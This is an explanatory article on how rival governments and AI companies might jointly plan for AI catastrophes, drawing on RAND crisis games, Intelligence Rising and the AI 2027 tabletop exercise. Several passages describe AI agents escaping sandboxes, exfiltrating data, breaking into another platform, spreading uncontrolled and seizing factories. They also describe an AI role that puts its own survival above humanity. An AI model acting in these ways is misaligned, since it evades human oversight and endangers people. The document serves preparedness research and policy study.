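# Joint contingency planning for worst-case AI scenarios among competing governments and organisations

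## What is a joint contingency plan for an AI emergency, and why would rivals make one?

A joint contingency plan for an AI emergency is an agreement on who will do what if an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. The parties may be governments, AI companies, research institutes, or the firms that run power grids and networks. The plan is joint because it needs action or information from two or more parties that do not answer to the same authority. They are often competitors and sometimes military rivals.

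### A fictional case

Suppose that one night the control systems of water and power plants begin to fail in a dozen countries. The attacking software changes as it spreads, and nobody knows who sent it. Country A's intelligence service sees commands coming from servers in Country B, its main rival, and suspects B's military. Analysts in Country B think the code looks like the work of an AI model that a company in Country A sells, so they suspect A.

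A security engineer at that company thinks there may be another explanation. Two days earlier, one of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) sent data out of a sealed test environment. The engineer cannot yet tell whether the agent started the attack, someone stole the model, or the timing is a coincidence.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | What lies beyond its reach |
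|---|---|---|---|
| The company | What its agents did, and what the model is capable of | Stop every copy on its own machines | Copies running elsewhere; the plants' networks |
| Government of A | That its own forces did not attack | Order companies and plants at home to disconnect | The company's records, unless it asks for the right ones; servers in B |
| Government of B | That its own forces did not attack; what is running on the suspect servers | Seize or isolate those servers | The company's records; plants in A |
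| Plant owners in many countries | What the software did on their networks | Disconnect and restore from backups | The origin of the attack |

The two governments might settle the matter quickly if they pooled these facts, but seeing only its own share gives each reason to suspect the other. Their powers are just as badly divided, because A can shut the model down at home but cannot stop the copies running in B.

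A wrong guess would have serious consequences. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which American players faced a similar unexplained attack. The players wanted to mobilise against China if China was responsible but to work closely with China if a rogue AI was, and they could not do both. The engineer's predicament also has a precedent. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between July 11 and 13, 2026, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on July 19.

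### The basic terms

The company in the story is a *frontier developer*, one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. If criminals or soldiers used its model to attack the plants, the case is *misuse*, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. If the agent acted without being told to and people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it, the case is *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use. The distinction matters in a crisis because misuse involves people who can be deterred, arrested or bargained with.

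People define loss of control differently, though. A United Nations scientific panel uses roughly the wording above, Hindustan Times reports. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". An agent that ignored a stop order for an hour and harmed nobody might meet only the panel's definition. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, criticises the phrase for covering very different events, from an unauthorised action to a system that no one can bring back under control. Two governments could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

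A plan therefore needs a *trigger*, an observable event or measurement that the parties have agreed will start a given response. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

*Attribution* means finding out who or what caused an incident and whether it was deliberate. *Containment* means stopping the system from spreading or acting further, for instance by isolating a data centre. Containment can begin before attribution. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. But the institute was running the test and had direct access to the machines. Containment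 is far harder with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail against any system that gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Planners call a step a *no-regret action* if it is worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. One example is strengthening the defences of power stations during the fictional attack.

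A *contingency plan* settles in advance who does what if a named event happens. A *playbook* is narrower and gives written step-by-step instructions for one type of incident. A plan for the fictional case might require the company to give its records to a particular government office within six hours. The playbook would specify which records the engineer should send, in what format, and whom to wake. Organisations run a *tabletop exercise* to find gaps in either document. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a facilitator presenting a scenario to a roomful of the people concerned and talking them through the questions it raises.

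### How planning differs from prevention and forecasting

Prevention tries to keep an attack from happening, for example by testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, or declining to train it. A contingency plan sets out what to do if those efforts fail. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt afterwards. Most contingency planning falls under absorbing and recovering. Their examples for cyberattacks include automatic shutdowns that isolate infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going, and offline backups from which operators can rebuild. The categories overlap, as they acknowledge. A rehearsed shutdown that stops an AI agent early in an attack, for instance, also prevents the harm it would have done later.

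A contingency plan sets out what to do if an event happens, so people can write one even if they disagree about how likely the event is or when it might come. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's crisis exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, similarly urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which developers build an AI more capable than people within five years.

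Contingency planning still requires some forecasting. To decide which scenarios to plan for and how much to spend on each, planners need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

### Three degrees of jointness

Rivals can prepare together to different extents. The loosest arrangement is parallel preparation, in which each party rehearses by itself and publishes what it learns. RAND's exercises with American players fit this description. AI companies also rehearse, though not always in public. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on the industry's worst-case preparations, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies involved. Lessons that become public can show a rival how the other side thinks, but neither side is obliged to contact the other.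 Most existing work appears to be of this kind, which produces material for a joint plan but not the plan itself.

Notification is a larger commitment, in which each party promises to warn the others when something goes wrong. The simplest instrument between states is an *incident channel*, an agreed line of communication for warning each other of a serious AI incident. The United States announced one with China in September 2026. In the fictional case, B could use such a line to ask A about the suspicious code before moving any troops.

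The line is of little use if the officials at either end cannot judge what they hear. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before that announcement about the planned talks between Washington and Beijing, argues that endorsement by leaders alone "produces a channel rather than a process". It says a process also needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise the next step.

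Coordinated action is the most demanding arrangement. The parties commit to taking specific steps when the trigger occurs. A disconnects certain data centres, B disconnects others, the company hands over its records, and each has some way to check that the rest have complied. Each party's safety then depends on a rival making a promised sacrifice in the middle of a crisis. Coordinated action requires this sacrifice as well as the candour that notification requires, so parties tend to start with less demanding arrangements.

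### The case for planning now

Joel Predd and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that governments should write these plans before they agree on what advanced AI will do. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Smith and colleagues, including Predd, argue that because AGI's effects could be enormous but nobody knows what form they will take, a government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policy made in advance. They think policy is more likely to come from crises and particular incidents that demand a response. They also argue that a government can prepare for a crisis even when it cannot agree on how to prevent one.

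In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use recent American history to support the point about crises. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd write that policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult versions of the crises that followed. They advise planning regardless of whether one is "bullish or bearish" about AI.

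The three crises show leaders improvising without a plan, but because they were chosen with hindsight, they cannot show that a plan would have helped. Chatham House, a policy institute, argues that crises seldom create new forms of governance and more often activate existing ones through rapid policy changes. If that is right, a treaty text or reporting procedure drafted in advance has a much better chance of being used than one that officials must invent during the emergency. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

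Preparing for emergencies may make officials too quick to use emergency powers. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns of this in American states, where laws written for floods and fires can let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. It also recommends settling the rules in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters and several state legislatures limited such powers only after governors had used them. The institute wants objective, verifiable triggers, and would not accept a company's internal warning as sufficient without independent scrutiny. This is a sensible guard against panic, but in the fictional case the engineer's internal warning is the earliest evidence anyone has. A plan would have to arrange the scrutiny in advance, or officials would lose hours finding someone to do it.

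Predd and his colleagues write about a single government. Their argument extends to rivals only if a crisis crosses borders and nobody can end it alone. Many incidents will not meet that condition. A company that can switch off its own misbehaving agent, for example, needs no treaty. When a crisis does meet it, rival governments have more reason to accept a contingency plan than preventive limits. A government that refuses to limit the training of AI models for fear of falling behind gives up much less by agreeing whom to call in an emergency.

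However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well measures of this general type work for AI. The argument for planning rests mostly on analogy with other kinds of disaster and on the modest cost of being ready.

### The scientists' call for a global plan

In September 2024, a group of scientists and policy experts called for a plan at the most demanding level. They met in Venice under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. In a *New York Times* interview republished by Portside, one participant, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, asked "who are you going to call?" if a catastrophe came in six months.

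IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for each state to first develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. Those authorities would then jointly develop "a global contingency plan" for the most serious incidents and catastrophic risks. An international regime to prevent the development of dangerous models would come only "in the longer term". The scientists put shared response before shared prevention, much as in the RAND argument.

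The statement also calls for the authorities to commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires (another term for triggers). An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures. States could enforce the standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. The statement does not specify who would disconnect what during an attack.

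The IDAIS signatures show that experts from rival countries, and even from rival companies, could agree on a text about emergencies. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator. An Anthropic employee and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed. The text does not bind any government. Ya-Qin Zhang claims in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the group's statements as a reference in making policy, but as one of the conveners he is hardly a neutral judge of that.

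### Two obstacles

Agreement on a text leaves two problems, and the fictional case contains both of them.

Rivals have reasons to hide information. The company fears lawsuits and competitors, and neither government wants to reveal how its spies work or which of its power stations are vulnerable. Yet Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking, so disclosure often depends on the party with the most to lose from it. The scientists in Venice asked for a way to communicate about risks without giving proprietary information to competitors, according to the article that Portside republished.

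Rivals also disagree about the threat. The *International AI Safety Report* records wide agreement among its experts on the core findings, but they differ on how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will be adequate. Governments have more reasons to differ because their armies and industries are at stake. This disagreement can lead one government to reject accurate information from another. Suppose the engineer is right, and A truthfully tells B that an agent escaped control and nobody meant any harm. If officials in B do not believe that AI systems escape control, they will take the explanation for a cover story.

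## How does a two-hour crisis exercise work, and what did American players conclude?

RAND has repeatedly run *Day After exercises* in which Americans play Country A's government during an attack, without reliable information about who started it. In this tabletop format, players face a crisis in two turns and sometimes then discuss what someone should have done beforehand. The format predates concern about advanced AI, and RAND first used it to study subjects such as the spread of nuclear weapons. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND later took national-security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through a fictional information-warfare crisis.

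The AI games run on the Infinite Potential platform. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

### Two turns and a look back

Ten to sixteen people take part, usually playing members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. A player given the Treasury, for example, should look after its interests but need not imitate any past or present secretary.

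Turn 1 opens with a briefing, in which a subject expert goes through intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government wants, what it could do and where each choice might lead. The players discuss courses of action that RAND's designers have written and presented as the work of the players' fictional staffs. They finish by making a recommendation to the president.

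In turn 2 the expert briefs the players again. The crisis has usually got worse, though sometimes it has only changed in a way nobody expected. RAND writes the scenario in advance, so even a wise decision in turn 1 does not prevent the events of turn 2. The facilitator ends by asking the players what they now think of their first response. Some sessions add *backcasting*, in which players return to the time before the crisis and consider what would have prevented it or made it milder.

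The scenario is normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today unless the scenario changes them. So if they find that the government cannot do something in the exercise, it probably cannot do it now.

Notetakers record what players ask for and what their discussion implies they would need. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario and sort the material into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A *key issue* is a judgement that the players' decisions depended on, and a *capability* is something the government would have to be able to do. In the fictional case of the failing water and power plants, a key issue would be whether B's military sent the code. A team that could examine the code within hours would be a capability, and the instructions for calling in that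 team and disconnecting the plants would be a *playbook*. The exercise has no winner and produces a list of things to prepare. Because the analysts infer some of the items, the list partly reflects their own judgement.

RAND's researchers kept the exercise short because they wanted ideas from many kinds of people rather than a long study of a few, given how uncertain AGI's effects are. They can repeat a two-hour session with new groups, and busy people are more likely to come if they have nothing to read beforehand. However, players don't have time to find out whether anyone could carry out their orders.

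### The Robot Insurgency games

One example of this format is Robot Insurgency, a scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion.

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, though the mix varied considerably between the four groups. The first group had 14 players: one current or former government principal, one current or former government staff member, ten senior analysts and two junior analysts. The second had 13: three principals, six senior analysts and four junior analysts. The third had 12: one government staff member, two senior analysts and nine junior analysts. Only the fourth consisted entirely of people from government, with three principals and eight staff. The results therefore should not be read as the view of American officials,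 although former deputy secretaries took part.

The serving officials came from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people whom others recommended. It wanted a mix of AI specialists and non-specialists, as there would be in a real crisis. However, many of those who came were already interested in AI, and they may have found a rogue agent more plausible than their colleagues would.

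Turn 1 takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack on the United States has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit what RAND calls cyber-physical systems, meaning software-controlled machines such as autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The government does not know who is responsible, but the players must decide how to respond. Their options include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems at home.

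A week passes between the turns. The players then learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that no one controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

### Why the response depended on the culprit

Every group spent part of turn 1 trying to work out who was behind the attack, because each answer led to a different recommendation. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

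The first and last of these responses are incompatible. Beijing would see mobilisation in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea as a sign that war might be coming, and a government that expects war is unlikely to open its networks to its opponent. If a rogue agent was responsible, mobilising would alienate the partner Washington most needed, but if China was the attacker, seeking its help would give an enemy time.

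Players had reason to wait for proof, but their fear of a second wave of attacks was a reason to act at once. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about what might come next pushed players towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive.

The president does not need to identify the culprit to make the most dangerous decision in turn 1. Two of the three explanations favour working with China and only one forbids it, so it would be enough to know with reasonable confidence whether China was involved. Smith and colleagues attach this question to the same key issue. Ruling out China may be quicker than finding the true source, especially if China can help and the United States believes what it hears.

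The players' three explanations also overlap, because an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be both Chinese in origin and rogue. Perhaps for this reason, players asked for the ability to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner and, separately, the ability to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Participants in all four runs suggested that the government invest in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

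The games are good evidence that people in this position would badly want to attribute the attack. They cannot show how a government would do so, because the players receive the answer in turn 2. Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly, to see how much that ability helps.

### What players would do in any case

Players also identified several no-regret actions. They would strengthen the digital defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that could become dangerous.

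Even "no-regret" steps can do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off every hospital or bank that depends on it, and its owners will regret the disruption if the machines turn out to be clean. But a government can take all of these steps at home without accusing anyone, so rivals may also be able to agree on them.

### The missing off switch

Players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down cyber-physical systems on a wide scale, and they did not know which ones were most at risk. They wanted to isolate the dangerous systems rather than turn everything off. The government would first have to know what machines are in use around the country, then get help at very short notice from the companies that make, sell and operate them. Some of those companies could be foreign, since many of the robots might be imported.

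One suggestion was a shutdown switch, but a software switch may fail once an attacker controls the software, so some players concluded that the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine. During backcasting, two of the groups raised security and civil rights concerns about putting such switches in a great many networked products, and they questioned whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

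Players had the same trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to take the most vulnerable facilities offline before the attack reached them, but they had no list of those facilities. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general for deciding what to disconnect first. They also couldn't estimate how much their own emergency measures would harm the economy and ordinary life. An official asked to cut a city's power to save its power station would want at least a rough estimate of the harm from either choice.

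### The missing analysts

The government would also need people who could quickly analyse an AI model, work out what it could do and design countermeasures. Players noted that most people with these skills work for private companies. They did not settle whether the government should build its own team or arrange rapid help from AI developers. Even with a team, the government would see only part of what the agents were doing and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for evidence. Some players wanted to capture a copy of the rogue model for study, which would also take considerable hacking skill.

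These shortages became much more serious in turn 2. Many players thought an effective response to agents this widespread might be nearly impossible. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They wanted to understand the agent's motives so they could try to communicate with it. They also wanted backups for systems such as finance, food and health care, in case the originals were beyond repair.

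All four groups recommended responses that would require coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this coordination. That is a good argument for repeating a short exercise with different people. It also suggests some caution about the resulting lists of needs, since a need that only one group mentioned can matter as much as one that every group mentioned.

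Two groups could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought the danger might justify a kind of civil defence in which citizens destroyed machines that could be turned against them. Others replied that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups agreed that the government would need a prepared message, whatever its content.

### When the threat is a virus or a rumour

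Another set of games replaced the cyberattack with a disease. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons.

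The players mainly disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Roughly, a force multiplier makes existing weapons programmes more effective, while a game changer alters who can have such a programme or what it can make. The two questions seem connected. If AI mostly helps those who already have the skills, watching a limited number of groups might be enough. If it gives the skills to almost anyone, there would be too many people to watch, and restricting the models would make more sense.

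Players also had to decide what would justify escalation, what might deter the states and groups seeking the weapons, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability, and also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring the technology and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning appeals for much the same reason as the no-regret actions in Robot Insurgency, because it is useful whether a virus comes from a laboratory accident, an attack or an animal.

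RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers a slower kind of attack. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND staff played members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and about jobs lost to AI, and the campaign later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

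Although the designers had made China the culprit, players struggled to attribute the campaign in time to act. Unlike in Robot Insurgency, the difficulty was telling where protest ended and foreign influence, hacking or sabotage began. A demonstration outside a data centre, for example, might consist of people with real grievances, some of whom have read Chinese propaganda and a few of whom plan to cut a cable. Players also found that even unconvincing hostile messages worked because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, a distrust that naming China would not remove.

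The games also showed that state and local officials might be the first to face the campaign, and might have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the AI systems involved. Allies could help with attribution and response but lacked ways to coordinate. RAND recommends naming in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state borders, setting up joint attribution with allies and forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. It also wants the government to treat public trust as a matter of national security, for example by supporting retraining for workers, and calls on AI companies to make credible safety commitments.

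### Five more scenarios

RAND has also produced a synthesis of 26 games run from June 2025 to February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, set in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. RAND presents the players' ideas as a guide to a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. It groups them into preparations needed beforehand, decisions likely to matter most once the event begins, and playbooks for getting through it. The intended readers include company leaders and civil society organisations as well as governments, a wider audience than you might expect from the Principals Committee games.

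Cyber Surprise is the most useful of the five to compare with Robot Insurgency. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter commentary on RAND's separate report about that scenario, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As the system comes into use, the United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

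As in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the players never established who was responsible for the attacks, but many were willing to escalate anyway. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some suggested stealing the model. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which would threaten the United States regardless of who had launched the attacks.

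This limits the main result of Robot Insurgency, that attribution decides the response, to cases where players are mainly reacting to an attack. If they see a rival's new capability as a threat in itself, many may act against the rival before they know who attacked them, and a plan that relied only on faster attribution would not restrain them.

### What the games have in common

The Two Moonshots scenario involves no attack, so it helps to separate the general findings from the particular ones. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have already achieved it and asks for government support. With no culprit to find, players disagreed about which danger was greater. Those most worried about falling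 behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those more concerned about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China in exchange for an understanding with it.

In all these games, the response depended on something the players did not know. This differed by scenario, and might be who had attacked, how much AI had changed the danger of biological weapons, or whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Some of the remedies were also specific to the scenario. Disease surveillance and retraining workers, for example, would do nothing about a hijacked delivery robot.

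The finding that recurs most clearly is that the government cannot see enough of what AI developers are doing. Players in Two Moonshots needed to check a company's claim to have built AGI. In Cyber Surprise they lacked reliable intelligence on the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. The Societal Warfare recommendations include better government insight into frontier AI development. Even games about unemployment and taxation arrived at a version of it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on a differently composed set of 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026, and recommends that the government learn to evaluate advanced AI for itself instead of relying on what the developers report. (Both sets include Business and Civil Society games from overlapping months, so the two totals may count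 some sessions twice.)

The calls for more playbooks also recur, but they are weaker evidence because the notetakers in a Day After exercise listen for playbooks that players want, and the analysts already have a heading for them. A report from this series that recommended no playbooks would be surprising. The reports are also not fully independent, since they share a method and some of their authors. Gregory Smith, for example, worked on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare and Two Moonshots.

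### Everyone on the same side

The players in the Robot Insurgency runs all advised the same president. They could disagree about what was best for the United States, but none were assigned to represent other interests. No one played a Chinese official deciding whether to believe the American account of a rogue agent, or a company whose lawyers were telling it not to share its records.

Much of what the players asked for depends on people like these. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand so that both sides would be familiar with the threat and could coordinate a response. Smith and colleagues list it among the capabilities that would improve American preparedness, along with backups for food and finance. The United States can build those backups by itself, but a back channel requires Chinese officials to take part. The targeted shutdown also depends on others,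 and would achieve little if manufacturers refused to cooperate or acted too slowly.

This limit is reasonable for exercises meant to show what one government should prepare, whatever their value as a guide to real crises. In Robot Insurgency, when a player proposed calling Beijing, the notetaker could record the proposal, but no one played the Chinese government. RAND has also used the format for 17 games in Europe or on European scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that European governments relied on whatever a developer chose to share. For relations between states, RAND designed a separate game, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), about how national leaders make decisions as AGI enters their societies.

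## What happens when players take the parts of competing states and companies?

In a game with opposing teams, someone plays the Chinese government, so an American player who proposes calling Beijing gets an answer. The answer may be unhelpful, because each team has its own aims. The player acting for China has to consider what Beijing would gain by telling the truth. A team playing an AI company may want to protect its lead over competitors even while its government demands its records.

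Unlike the players in one of RAND's Day After exercises, opposing teams can know things the others don't, plan in private, and lie. A game between them can therefore test whether a message its writers thought reassuring also reassures its recipients, which a discussion within one government cannot do.

Many of these games cover months or years of imagined time, so teams can sign an agreement, break it and deal with the consequences. Because AI would keep improving in that time, the designers need rules for how fast it improves and what players can do to change that. If the rules have a superhuman system arrive in the third turn whatever players do, for example, no team can find out whether slowing down would have worked.

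Somebody must also decide what happens when one team attacks and another defends. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts games by how much of this judging they need. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, a facilitator asks players what they would do and why, and their choices generally don't alter the story. A tabletop exercise takes more preparation, and a facilitator usually rules on the results of players' actions, sometimes using written rules. Full-scale wargames can last more than a week and take a year to plan. A Day After exercise is closer to a decision game by this standard, because RAND writes the second turn in advance.

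### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game with opposed teams is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had the idea in 2017, after taking part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* web page. The early versions had no fixed structure. A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first complete rules, which the game's designers developed further at a second workshop in February 2020.

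Players form four teams, two representing states, such as the United States and China, and two representing multinational technology companies, such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI.

The possible advances come from a technology tree, a chart of how advances depend on each other. It includes basic research and practical applications, and the teams explore it by choosing where to put their effort. This gives players some control over the direction of AI, but the order in which advances become possible is the designers' assumption.

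All four teams commit to their actions before seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. Suppose the American team offers China a treaty on testing dangerous models. In the same turn, the Chinese team decides to steal a model from an American company, and that company decides to hide a breakthrough from Washington. When the facilitator reveals the results, the Americans learn of the theft just as China receives their offer. The treaty already looks doubtful, although neither team has broken a promise.

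The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and abstract measures of its "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power". Players' actions change these numbers, which help determine how later actions turn out. A state with little cyber power would therefore be unwise to rely on stealing a rival's model.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total, an average of between four and five hours each. An expert in eliciting judgements collected the lessons by asking the game's three senior facilitators a structured set of questions.

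The facilitators concluded that races to build advanced AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Company and national interests were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

The rules help explain why agreements might be fragile. Every team chooses its actions in secret, so a government that signs a treaty in one turn cannot see whether its partner is keeping it in the next. Theft makes agreements even more fragile, because a company that slows down to test its model gains little safety if a rival can steal the model and skip the tests.

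The limit of two policy actions also discourages safety work. A team that uses one action on safety has only one left for trade, espionage, diplomacy and everything else, while a competitor may use both to get ahead. Players can easily put safety off until late in the game without ever deciding that it is unimportant. The limit is fairly realistic, since real cabinets and boards are also short of attention, but players might start safety work earlier if the designer allowed three actions.

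These are facilitators' observations, not results from controlled experiments in which, for example, matching games were run with and without a treaty to compare how they ended. The observers also had an interest in the game, since Avin and two of his co-authors had developed it over several years and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game is used mainly for teaching.

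The game deliberately places its teams in conditions resembling a race, so the fact that they race is weak evidence about real governments. It is more informative that the teams kept negotiating, because the rules don't require them to.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, but another well-known game assigns a player to that role. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the game around *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems become better than people at AI research and help to produce superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario. The scenario in turn sets the pace of the game, so the two are not independent evidence for each other.

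The roles vary a little between exercises. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a session at a community space, lists the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Players are meant to act as their party realistically would, given what it knows and wants. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

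In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. He began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued. The roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The dice reflect a view he shares with the AI Futures Project, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers want.

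His character then grew more capable every round, following the pace in *AI 2027*, and became better at training its own successors. Players in Intelligence Rising choose which advances to pursue on a technology tree, whereas players in this game must cope with a timetable the forecasters wrote, unless they find a way to interrupt it.

Adler, who plays the AI, points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would make better plans. The other players may therefore face too easy an opponent, though the facilitator may also allow the AI's player a scheme that would fail in reality. It is hard to know which error is larger.

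The scenario has two written endings, one of which is a disaster for humanity. Players can also reach other endings, and games have ended in opposite ways. In the first of two variants described by one player, the humans won easily after an unusually cautious and capable American government led an international agreement to pause AI development. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

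In the second, China was the cautious and capable one, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and it had nothing to offer an American side that would not compromise. A member of the project thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

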